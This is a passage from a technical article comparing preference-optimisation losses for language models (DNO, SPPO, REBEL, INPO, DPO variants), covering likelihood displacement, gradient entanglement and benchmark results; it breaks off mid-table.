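The filter relies on a further approximation, because it uses rating gaps in place of win-rate gaps, and a larger rating gap can correspond to a smaller win-rate gap. Suppose the higher-rated of two answers always wins and ties count as half. If five answers score 6, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best one has a win rate of 1 against the rest and each of the others has a win rate of 0.375, so a rating gap of one corresponds to a win-rate gap of 0.625. If the scores are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the answers scoring 6 and 4 have win rates of 1 and 0.5, so a rating gap of two corresponds to a win-rate gap of 0.5.

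The practical version keeps only one part of the derived algorithm, a rule for choosing pairs. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of iterative DPO and suggest that a carefully designed one could approach the Nash equilibrium. Their theorem doesn't establish this, since it concerns the derived loss. Tsai and colleagues note that the practical procedure approximates the exact update without inheriting its guarantees.

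### Varying the rating gap

If labels near 1 were important, pairs with larger rating gaps should train a better model. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap from one to five points, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, three rounds, and at most 2,000 training steps per round. They measured the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o also as the judge:

| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate |
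|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The results span only 2.4 points and show no steady trend. Each setting is a single run, and Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few points as suggestive at most. The number of pairs falls by a factor of 80 across the table, so cleaner labels could have offset the loss from having less data. Larger gaps also make the rejected responses very poor, which changes the kind of comparison.

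The sweep gives no sign that the approximation improves with the gap, but it doesn't test the approximation directly. A direct test would require a run with the derived soft labels or, as Tsai and colleagues suggest, a sweep over beta at a fixed gap. They ran neither and say they have not measured whether the approximation is valid.

Rosset and colleagues tested filtering by running offline DPO for one epoch, once on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and once on only the 42,000 whose ratings differed by at least one point out of ten. The filtered run scored 11.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the unfiltered run 9.6%. With 805 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so this is modest evidence that removing the closest pairs helps.

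### REBEL's squared loss on differences

REBEL, Gao and colleagues' method, keeps the real-valued target that practical DNO gives up. It fits differences in reward with a squared loss:

REBEL loss = (beta × margin − (reward of y1 − reward of y2))²

If the reward is the win rate, REBEL and the derived DNO loss have the same best margin and similar shapes. Win-rate differences never exceed 1, so the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, and DNO's loss is roughly a constant plus one eighth of REBEL's. For A and C, this approximation gives a drop of 0.0231 in DNO's loss from the reference to the best margin, and the actual drop is 0.0226.

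REBEL's relation to SPPO follows from expanding the squares, as with IPO. Let a and b again be beta times the two log-ratios, and let p and q be the two win rates:

(a − (p − 1/2))² + (b − (q − 1/2))² = 1/2 × (a − b − (p − q))² + 1/2 × (a + b − (p + q − 1))²

The left side is SPPO's loss for the pair, up to a constant factor. The first term on the right is half of REBEL's loss, and the second penalises a common shift. Wu and colleagues describe the difference between the two methods in terms of log Z, which SPPO approximates by a constant and REBEL cancels.

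The two losses also use different baselines. SPPO compares each win rate with 1/2, so in the first step on A and C it pushes A up with weight 0.14 and C down with weight 0.29. REBEL compares the two responses with each other, so it pushes A up and C down, both with weight 0.43. Gao and colleagues show that using the second response as a baseline reduces noise in the gradient.

Gao and colleagues' guarantee requires only that the regression be accurate on average over the training distribution. If its mean squared error is at most e, then after T rounds at least one of the policies falls short of any chosen competitor by no more than a constant times √(1/T) + √(C × e). Here C is the largest ratio between the competitor's probability of a response and that response's probability under the distribution that supplies one response of each pair. If the competitor produces some response 100 times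 as often as this distribution does, C is at least 100 and the error term is at least ten times √e. The result is for a fixed reward, and an appendix extends it to cyclic preferences.

Their summarisation experiments provide a fairly direct test of real-valued targets against hard labels. They replaced REBEL's loss with the DPO loss, took the labels from the sign of the reward difference, and called the result iterative DPO. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones:

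| Model size | Iterative DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 47.2% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 63.1% | 70.2% |

These are averages over three runs, and the gaps are several times the variation between runs. For the smaller model, REBEL also moved further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 32.6 compared with 29.7, so part of its gain there may come from a larger step. For the larger model, the divergences were close, at 29.0 and 28.1. The rewards came from a reward model rather than from win rates, so the experiment supports keeping the size of a preference but does not test the game-theoretic part.

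### INPO and binary verdicts

REBEL needs a number for each response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, fit win-rate differences without estimating any win rates. Their method, INPO, draws two responses from the current policy, asks the judge which is better, and minimises a squared loss. Leaving out an extra term discussed below, the loss is

INPO loss = (margin − 1/(2 × beta))²

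This is the IPO loss, with the current policy as the reference. Every pair has the same target, yet over many pairs the best margins equal the win-rate differences divided by beta. The reason is that either response can win. At beta = 1 the target is +0.5 when A beats C and −0.5 when C beats A, so with A winning nine times in ten it averages 0.4. For the three pairs in the example:

| Pair | Average target from single verdicts | Difference in win rates |
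|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.43 |

No policy can meet all three average targets, because the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C must equal the margin between A and C. The last column is the least-squares fit to these targets, weighting each pair by how often the policy produces it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general if both responses come from the current policy.

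Their experiments don't meet that condition. They sample eight responses per prompt, use a knockout tournament to find the best and worst, and then compare those two directly. This takes 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. They keep the two responses as a training pair only if the best one wins the direct comparison, so the recorded verdict always favours the tournament's winner and every pair pulls towards the full target of 1/(2 × beta). As with SPPO's hard labels, this selection exaggerates preferences that the theory would average.

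The extra term is a pull towards the original model, with strength tau. INPO measures the margin against a blend of two policies, giving weight tau/beta to the original model and the rest to the current one. The blend affects only the difference between the two responses, so the loss still doesn't constrain a shift common to both. The pull also gives the game a unique equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to it, so averaging over rounds is unnecessary. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T rounds is at most 32 / (tau² × (T + 1)), though the bound is higher if log-ratios are large. At tau = 0.01, this bound drops below one nat only after about 320,000 rounds. The experiments ran for three rounds, and removing the pull lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 42.6% to 41.6%.

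Zhang and colleagues also trained SPPO and iterative DPO from the same starting model with the same preference model. SPPO reached 32.8% and iterative DPO 28.5%. A loss that does not penalise the common shift can thus outperform one that does. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that difference, because INPO also differs in its step size and its pull towards the original model. The baseline results also come from Zhang and colleagues' own runs.

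Sampling from the current policy can be inefficient. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can need a number of samples that grows exponentially as the penalty for leaving the original model shrinks. The difficulty arises when the model almost never writes the informative responses. With a penalty weight of 0.01, their worst case can leave INPO far from equilibrium with a probability of at least one half even after about nine billion samples. At 0.1 the bound is too weak to be useful, and it applies to one constructed problem rather than typical data. DNO's use of answers from a stronger model may ease this difficulty in practice, since the trained model would rarely produce such responses itself.

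Nan and colleagues propose sampling some responses from a separate exploring policy. They also add a term that rewards the policy for keeping its own recent samples likely, in order to stabilise the updates. This term changes under a common shift, unlike the win-rate differences in the rest of their loss.

The methods compare as follows, with DPO in its usual form:

| Method | What the loss fits | Label | Treatment of log Z | Effect of a common shift on the loss |
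|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Margin, with no finite target | Hard | Cancels | None |
| SPPO | Each log-ratio, to eta × (win rate − 1/2) | Estimated win rate | Replaced by eta/2 | Changes the loss |
| REBEL | Margin, to reward difference / beta | Real-valued reward difference | Cancels | None |
| INPO | Margin against a blend of current and original models, to 1/(2 × beta) | Hard | Cancels | None |
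| DNO as derived | Margin, to win-rate difference / beta | Soft, between 0.27 and 0.73 | Cancels | None |
| DNO as run | Margin, with no finite target | Hard, from pairs with a large rating gap | Cancels | None |

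## Checking how the chosen and rejected likelihoods move

The losses of DPO and DNO depend only on the margin, so they can fall whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. SPPO's loss does depend on each log-ratio, but at eta = 1000 a run can end long before either one nears its target. With all three losses, finding out how the chosen and rejected likelihoods moved requires measuring each one separately.

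### What to log

Any code that computes one of these losses already has both log-ratios for every pair, so it only needs to record them alongside the margin. A mean can hide large drops in some responses, which a median and a low percentile would show. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) plotted the log-ratios of all 92,900 chosen responses in a training set after one epoch of DPO, and a significant share had fallen severely.

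The likelihoods should be plotted separately for held-out pairs, because a fall on the training pairs alone could be a side effect of fitting them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that DPO also lowered the average likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses on the UltraFeedback test set. Using the same held-out pairs throughout also makes it possible to track individual responses across checkpoints.

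SPPO and DNO reset the reference policy every round, which sets all log-ratios back to zero. A held-out response that loses 8 nats in each of three rounds has lost 24 in total, but no single round's curve goes below −8. Recording the log-ratio against the original model as well shows the total drop.

Comparisons between runs also depend on whether log-probabilities are totals for the whole response or averages per token. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots totals for DPO and SPPO but averages for IPO, because the training library used in the paper averages log-probabilities for the IPO loss.

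The curves show that the recorded responses have become less likely, but not which responses have become more likely. Generating new answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint and comparing them with the chosen and rejected ones can show this. If the answers are a single word, the model's next-token probabilities show it directly.

### When one DPO step lowers the chosen response

Let g_w and g_l again be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step on a single pair, along g_w − g_l, has these effects, up to a constant factor:

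- change in the chosen log-probability: g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l
- change in the rejected log-probability: g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l

Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the inner product g_w · g_l ties each response's change to the other's gradient. The chosen response rises only if the inner product is smaller than its own squared gradient norm, g_w · g_w. The rejected response falls only if the inner product is smaller than g_l · g_l. That leaves three possible outcomes:

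| Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Both fall |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | Both rise |

The chosen response's likelihood cannot fall while the rejected response's likelihood rises, because the margin changes by the squared length of g_w − g_l, which is never negative. In the middle row the margin grows by 2, so someone who logged only the margin would see no problem.

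Equivalently, the chosen response's likelihood rises if the cosine of the angle between the gradients is below the length of g_w divided by the length of g_l. In the middle row, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio of lengths is 0.5, so the chosen response's likelihood falls. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient is often the longer one, which is why both likelihoods fall together more often than they rise together.

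On the UltraFeedback test set, with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, Yang and colleagues found a positive inner product for 71.4% of pairs. This is an upper bound on the share of pairs whose chosen response would become less likely, since that also requires the inner product to exceed the chosen response's squared norm. The inner product was smaller than the rejected response's squared norm in 81.7% of pairs. By the condition above, a DPO step on one of the other 18% or so would not make the rejected response less likely.

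Each training step uses many pairs, and each pair's update also affects the responses in the others. Suppose a pair's own gradient would raise the log-likelihood of its chosen response by 0.5, but each of the 63 other pairs in the batch lowers it by 0.01. The log-likelihood then falls by 0.13, even though the pair satisfies the condition.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) saw this difference in an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. One training step on a single pair raised the chosen response's likelihood, lowered the rejected one's and barely moved those of unrelated responses, but one step on a whole dataset lowered the likelihoods of many chosen responses. Their theorem predicts that a response's likelihood rises whenever it wins more often in the data than the model currently implies, so every response that always wins should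 become more likely at the first step. Kim and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the effect of one response's update on another, which the theorem leaves out and which is strongest between responses with related meanings.

### Why similar responses fall together

Responses that share many tokens have similar gradients, and Yuan and colleagues work out the consequences for two responses that differ in one word. The tokens before that word have identical contexts, so the upward and downward pushes on their likelihoods cancel. At the word itself, DPO raises the likelihood of the chosen version and lowers that of the rejected one, as intended, but the identical tokens after it cause problems.

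Suppose the model gives one of these later tokens probability 0.9 after the chosen opening and 0.8 after the rejected one. DPO pushes the token's logit up in the first context and down in the second. The size of each push is one minus the token's probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. If the contexts are so similar that both pushes act on the same logit, the net push is downward. With only one alternative token, a step of size one then changes the token's log-probability after the chosen opening by −0.02.

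The same step raises the differing word's log-probability by 1 if both versions started equally likely. Fifty later tokens like this one would cancel that gain, and a longer shared ending would make the chosen response less likely overall. The argument depends on the shared tokens being more probable after the chosen opening than after the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work by Pal and colleagues, which found that DPO lowers the chosen response's log-probability on datasets where the two responses differ by only a few edits.

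To test the argument, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response gave the opposite one. The chosen response became more likely when each response was only the word "Positive" or "Negative", but less likely when both responses had the same ending after the label. Its likelihood fell further with a long ending than with a short one. The gradients of the two opposing labels had a negative inner product, while those of some identical tokens pointed in almost the same direction.

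The gradient condition did not predict these falls. The inner product stayed below the limit with both the short and the long endings, but the likelihood of the chosen response still fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. The condition is therefore useful for explaining why similar pairs are risky, but it can't replace measuring the log-ratios.

Preference datasets contain many such pairs. Yang and colleagues found one in UltraFeedback whose chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." Identical responses have identical gradients, so DPO learns nothing from this pair and the loss on it stays at log 2. In another pair, both answers report that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that he is the protagonist.

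### Displacement towards the opposite meaning

Shared endings cannot be the whole explanation, because the chosen response can fall even when both responses are single tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. They had first fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, so these started out likely. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

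| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
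| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. Llama-3-8B has the largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, but it is harmless because the model still answers yes. The dangerous cases are those where the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings. IPO gave similar results, as expected, since its loss also depends only on the margin.

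The cause is how a model turns its internal state into a choice of token. The state is a vector, each token has its own output vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of the two. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points in that direction.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes", as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the output vectors be (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", where the first coordinate measures agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), which points towards agreement. Moving the hidden state by this vector changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. The margin between "No" and "Never"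 grows by 2 nats, but the model is now almost as likely to answer "Yes" as "No".

Yuan and colleagues had proved that the likelihood of the chosen response always rises when both responses are single tokens. Their proof assumes that training changes only the output vectors, not the internal state, and that the model starts with equal probability on a limited set of tokens. Razin and colleagues let the internal state change too, as it does in ordinary training, and found that the guarantee no longer holds.

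The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference learning to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred responses. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Sampling a few answers would have revealed this shift, which a loss curve would not show.

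They also derived a score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that flags risky pairs before training. It adds up the model's internal states over all token positions of each response, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. CHES has the same form as the gradient condition, with internal states in place of gradients. A high score means the model represents the two responses as similar. On UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while simpler measures of similarity did not. In the refusal experiment, removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response's likelihood.

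### SPPO and DPO on the same pairs

Yuan and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with a range of losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained for one epoch and tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs. With DPO at beta = 0.1, both responses tended to become less likely, the rejected one more so. With SPPO, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. SPPO's separate targets should produce this behaviour, and this result is the most direct evidence that they do.

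The result is harder to explain than it looks, because SPPO's first step on a pair with symmetric targets is parallel to DPO's. Yuan and colleagues derive a condition under which SPPO raises the chosen response. The inner product must be smaller than the chosen response's squared norm times

(1/beta − log-probability of chosen) / (1/beta + log-probability of rejected)

Log-probabilities are negative, so this factor exceeds 1 from the start. If both are −139 nats and 1/beta is 1000, it is 1.32, which makes the condition easier to meet than DPO's. But the SPPO loss of Wu and colleagues uses log-ratios, not raw log-probabilities. With hard labels, the factor should be

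(eta/2 − log-ratio of chosen) / (eta/2 + log-ratio of rejected)

Both log-ratios start at zero, so the factor is 1 at the first step, the same as for DPO. While both terms are positive, the factor exceeds 1 only when the average of the two log-ratios is below zero.

How soon SPPO corrects a joint fall depends on eta, and the gradients from the earlier example (squared norms 1 and 4, inner product 1.5) give a rough idea. There the chosen response starts to recover when the factor reaches 1.5. If the gradients kept the same lengths and overlap throughout, small steps on SPPO's loss would lead to these values:

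| eta | Lowest log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected at that point | Log-ratio of rejected when chosen is back at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1000 | −19 | −154 | −251 |

Gradients would not stay constant over changes of hundreds of nats, but the comparison still shows that with eta = 10 the recovery would begin almost immediately, while with eta = 1000 a short run might end before the recovery began.

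Yuan and colleagues do not give the eta they used, but they call 1/beta "extremely large", so an early recovery is unlikely to explain the rising curve. If their code used raw log-probabilities, as their formula does, SPPO would have favoured the chosen response from the first step. The two losses also weight pairs differently as training goes on, because DPO's gradient shrinks on pairs with a wide margin while SPPO's hardly changes when eta is large. The published details are not enough to tell which of these explains the curves.

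The experiment also differs from SPPO as Wu and colleagues run it, because it used fixed pairs of summaries with hard labels, while their algorithm trains on the model's own responses with estimated win rates. Early versions of their abstract claimed that SPPO raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which DPO and IPO could not trivially achieve. The current abstract omits this claim, but the paper still argues that the targets push the two likelihoods in those directions. Anyone who chooses SPPO for this property can check for it in the likelihood curves of their own run.

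### When a fall is harmless

A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is not always a mistake. In the running example, the ideal update makes B less likely, even though B would usually be chosen over C. The chosen response is only the better of two, and when pairs are sampled from the model itself, there may be many better responses.

Some decline in average log-likelihood is unavoidable for such pairs. The average log-ratio over ordinary samples from the reference policy is the negative of a KL divergence, so any change to the policy makes it negative (−0.013 in the ideal update for A, B and C), although the chosen responses can still rise as a group. This rule is weaker when the pairs are the best and worst of several samples. Yuan and colleagues also consider the ideal movement unclear when both responses come from a model still in training.

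A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is more concerning when that response is worth imitating, such as a stronger model's answer or a human solution to a mathematics or coding problem, because the model is then moving away from what the data should teach it. The DNO experiments used chosen responses from both GPT-4-Turbo and the model being trained. Logging the likelihoods of these two groups separately would show whether the model is becoming less likely to give GPT-4-Turbo's answers or is only replacing its own.

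In safety training, the rejected response may matter more than the chosen one. If the rejected response is harmful, a rise in both likelihoods is a failure even if the margin grows. Yuan and colleagues show a run on TL;DR in which both likelihoods rose, especially towards the end of training.

A model's answers can also improve while the likelihood of the chosen responses falls. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the average likelihood of the chosen test responses but raised the model's MT-Bench score from 5.64 to 6.51. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that a GPT-4-class model grades out of 10.

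Pipano and colleagues tracked a similar fall in chosen likelihood over longer training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's. After one epoch of DPO, many chosen responses had already become less likely, yet the model won 51.8% of comparisons. The win rate then dropped to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four.

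Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely in each of the next three. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a smaller model trained on UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57%. These results suggest that a continuing fall is a stronger reason to stop training than an early one, particularly if sampled answers are also getting worse. They don't prove that the falling likelihoods caused the worse summaries, since training too long could cause both.

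### Remedies that keep a pairwise loss

Several methods change DPO's loss to protect the chosen response. They act at different times, which the gradients from the earlier example make visible. Normalised gradients, in the last row, are a proposal by Yuan and colleagues:

| Method | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | −0.425 | −2.3 | 1.875 |
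| DPO-Shift, factor 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| DPO-Positive, once its penalty holds the chosen response in place | 0 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| SquaredPO, first step | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Normalised gradients | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

DPO-Positive, the method of Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, it is the DPO loss with beta × margin replaced by

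beta × margin − lambda × max(0, −log-ratio of chosen)

The two policies with a margin of 2.08 have the same DPO loss, 0.118. With beta = 1 and lambda = 50, the policy that makes A more likely keeps that loss. The policy that favours B has lowered A's log-ratio to −0.223, so its loss rises to about 9.1.

While the penalty is active, the chosen gradient has 51 times the weight of the rejected one. In the example, such a step would raise the rejected response's likelihood even more than the chosen one's. The penalty switches off once the chosen response's likelihood returns to its reference value, so training tends to alternate between having the penalty on and off. If this keeps the chosen response's likelihood constant, the rejected one's still falls, but more slowly than under DPO.

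In the TL;DR runs by Yuan and colleagues, DPO-Positive and three losses that include a term for imitating the chosen response all consistently raised that response's likelihood. This is probably desirable when distilling from a stronger model, but it is harder to justify when the chosen response is only the better of two weak samples.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor below 1 before subtracting it, so shifting both log-ratios by the same amount changes the loss. With a factor of 0.95, lowering both by 100 nats raises the loss as much as losing 5 nats of margin. The factor also multiplies the inner product in the gradient condition, so the chosen response's likelihood in the example rises only if the factor is below 0.67. Yang and colleagues prove that the method trades margin for chosen likelihood whenever the inner product is positive and smaller than the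 squared norm of the rejected response's gradient.

A factor of 0.95 hardly changes a single training step, but its effect accumulates. After training, the perplexity of the chosen test responses was 4.5 with DPO-Shift and 19.0 with DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss in nats per token, so the losses differ by about 1.45 nats per token, or 289 nats for a response of 200 tokens.

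The effect on quality is much less clear. On MT-Bench, DPO-Shift with Llama 3 8B scored 6.74 at a factor of 0.9, 6.44 at 0.95 and 6.12 at 0.5, compared with 6.51 for DPO. A factor as low as 0.5 appears to weaken the contrast between responses too much, but the scores nearer 1 vary without a pattern. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when the factor was close to 1. However, their judge assessed responses partly by their closeness to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed to keep the chosen response likely.

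In another run with a factor of 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. When the factor is above 1, the incentive reverses, and the loss rewards the joint fall in log-ratios that the method is supposed to prevent. At 1.05, lowering both log-ratios by 100 nats reduces the loss as much as gaining 5 nats of margin.

SquaredPO, by Pipano and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a different measure of distance. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, but each response has its own beta, which is the usual beta divided by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, so a response that has become half as likely has twice the beta. Pipano and colleagues interpret this as stronger regularisation that pulls the response's probability back towards its old value.

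In the experiment, the chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but much less so than under DPO. Only 4.21% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so in every later epoch. After four epochs, SquaredPO won 51.0% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 34.7%.

The formula suggests a simpler reason for the smaller fall. The rejected response's beta also grows as the response becomes less likely, so the loss approaches zero very quickly. Both methods used beta = 0.01. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability, SquaredPO's loss drops to 0.007 once the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −4.7, while DPO's reaches the same value only at −500. A DPO run with beta = 1 would also slow down after about 5 nats, but the experiments include no such run, so we cannot tell whether the smaller fall comes from the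 form of the loss or the strength of regularisation. With a win rate of 51.0%, the SquaredPO model was also barely better than the one it started from.

SquaredPO's loss does not itself penalise a fall in both the chosen and rejected likelihoods. With beta = 0.01, the policy that favours B makes C even less likely, and so has a lower loss (0.586) than the policy that makes A more likely (0.640). Pipano and colleagues state that they proved their condition on the distance measure to be necessary but not sufficient for avoiding displacement, and this example confirms that it is not sufficient.

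Gradient normalisation divides each response's gradient by its norm before subtracting the rejected gradient from the chosen one. For a single pair and a small step, this guarantees that the chosen response's likelihood does not fall and the rejected one's does not rise, however much the two overlap. It requires a separate gradient for each response, whereas DPO needs only one for the whole batch, and it does not address interference from other pairs. Yuan and colleagues also suggest a loss that compares only the tokens that distinguish the two responses, which would exclude shared endings. They report no training runs for either idea.

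## Judging the trained models

Finding out whether training improved a model's answers requires comparing the answers themselves, because likelihood curves show only how its probabilities changed. Most published comparisons of SPPO, DNO and DPO rely on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. A regression estimates how much a difference in length affects the verdicts, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length.

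Choosing between losses requires runs that differ only in the loss. The DNO experiments use the DPO loss, so comparing DNO with DPO tests two ways of making training pairs. Of the two newer methods, only SPPO also changes the loss in practice.

### Three losses from the same start

Wu and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds with SPPO, DPO and IPO, using the same prompts, the same PairRM judge and the same rule for selecting pairs. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge on AlpacaEval. They also tested a model that the company Snorkel AI had trained from the same start with three rounds of DPO, again with PairRM and the same split of the prompts:

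| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 41.93 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 | 32.30 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 | 39.20 |
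| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | 37.45 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 | 42.68 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 | 36.77 |

After one round the three losses are within about a point of each other on the length-controlled score. That fits the earlier calculation that SPPO at eta = 1000 starts with nearly the same steps as DPO. The gap opens in later rounds, where SPPO keeps improving while DPO and IPO fall back. (The paper's text gives IPO's win rate as 25.45%, which does not appear in its table, but SPPO is ahead of that figure too.)

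The third-round gap between SPPO and DPO is too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts. With 805 prompts, a raw win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and SPPO leads DPO by 7.6 points. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, but the replication of SPPO in *RSPO* gives a rough estimate. Its length-controlled win rates in the first three rounds were 26.36%, 28.38% and 29.17%, between 0.6 and 1.6 points above the published figures. These differences are smaller than the 6.2-point length-controlled gap between SPPO and DPO in round three.

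Length doesn't explain the gap either, because the third-round SPPO and DPO models write answers of almost the same average length. But IPO's answers became more than 50% longer in its second round, as its length-controlled score began to fall.

SPPO's advantage is larger still on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The SPPO model ended slightly above the starting model's score, while the DPO model lost almost ten points. Snorkel's DPO model lost five, and Rosset and colleagues' DNO model fell from 63.5 to 54.2 over three rounds, even though its average over six reasoning and knowledge tests rose. Three separate efforts with the DPO loss thus produced models that were worse at mathematics. Falling probabilities for correct solutions could have caused this, but so could a general drift towards chat-style answers, and these runs don't show which. Anyone who trains on chat preferences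 with the DPO loss has reason to check mathematics separately.

### How much tuning explains

Snorkel's DPO-trained model weakens the case for SPPO's loss. It scored 26.39%, compared with 24.23% for the best round of Wu and colleagues' own DPO, and so closed half of the gap to SPPO. On MT-Bench's 80 graded conversations, Snorkel's model scored 7.58 and SPPO 7.59. The starting model had already scored 7.51, and Wu and colleagues' DPO model ended at 7.09. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 23.3 and Snorkel's model 20.7, a gap of about one standard error of the difference.

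SPPO still has the advantage of giving shorter answers and doing better at mathematics. But if Snorkel's model had been the only DPO baseline, SPPO's lead on the chat benchmarks would have been small rather than clear.

Wu and colleagues tried to tune each method fairly by choosing, for each loss, the settings with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. But PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo rank the results differently. When PairRM compares the final models directly, IPO beats SPPO in the third round, although IPO scores 8.5 points lower on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long answers, which IPO exploited. If so, tuning by PairRM may have steered IPO towards settings that GPT-4 Turbo would score lower. A different selection rule might have produced a better IPO model and a narrower gap with SPPO.

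SPPO outperformed iterative DPO in Zhang and colleagues' INPO experiments. This is some evidence from another team for SPPO's advantage, but both methods were baselines there, so that team had no stake in tuning either one well.

### Running SPPO for longer

*RSPO*, a 2025 paper that shares two authors with the SPPO paper, extended the Mistral run to nine rounds. SPPO's length-controlled score peaked in the third:

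| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
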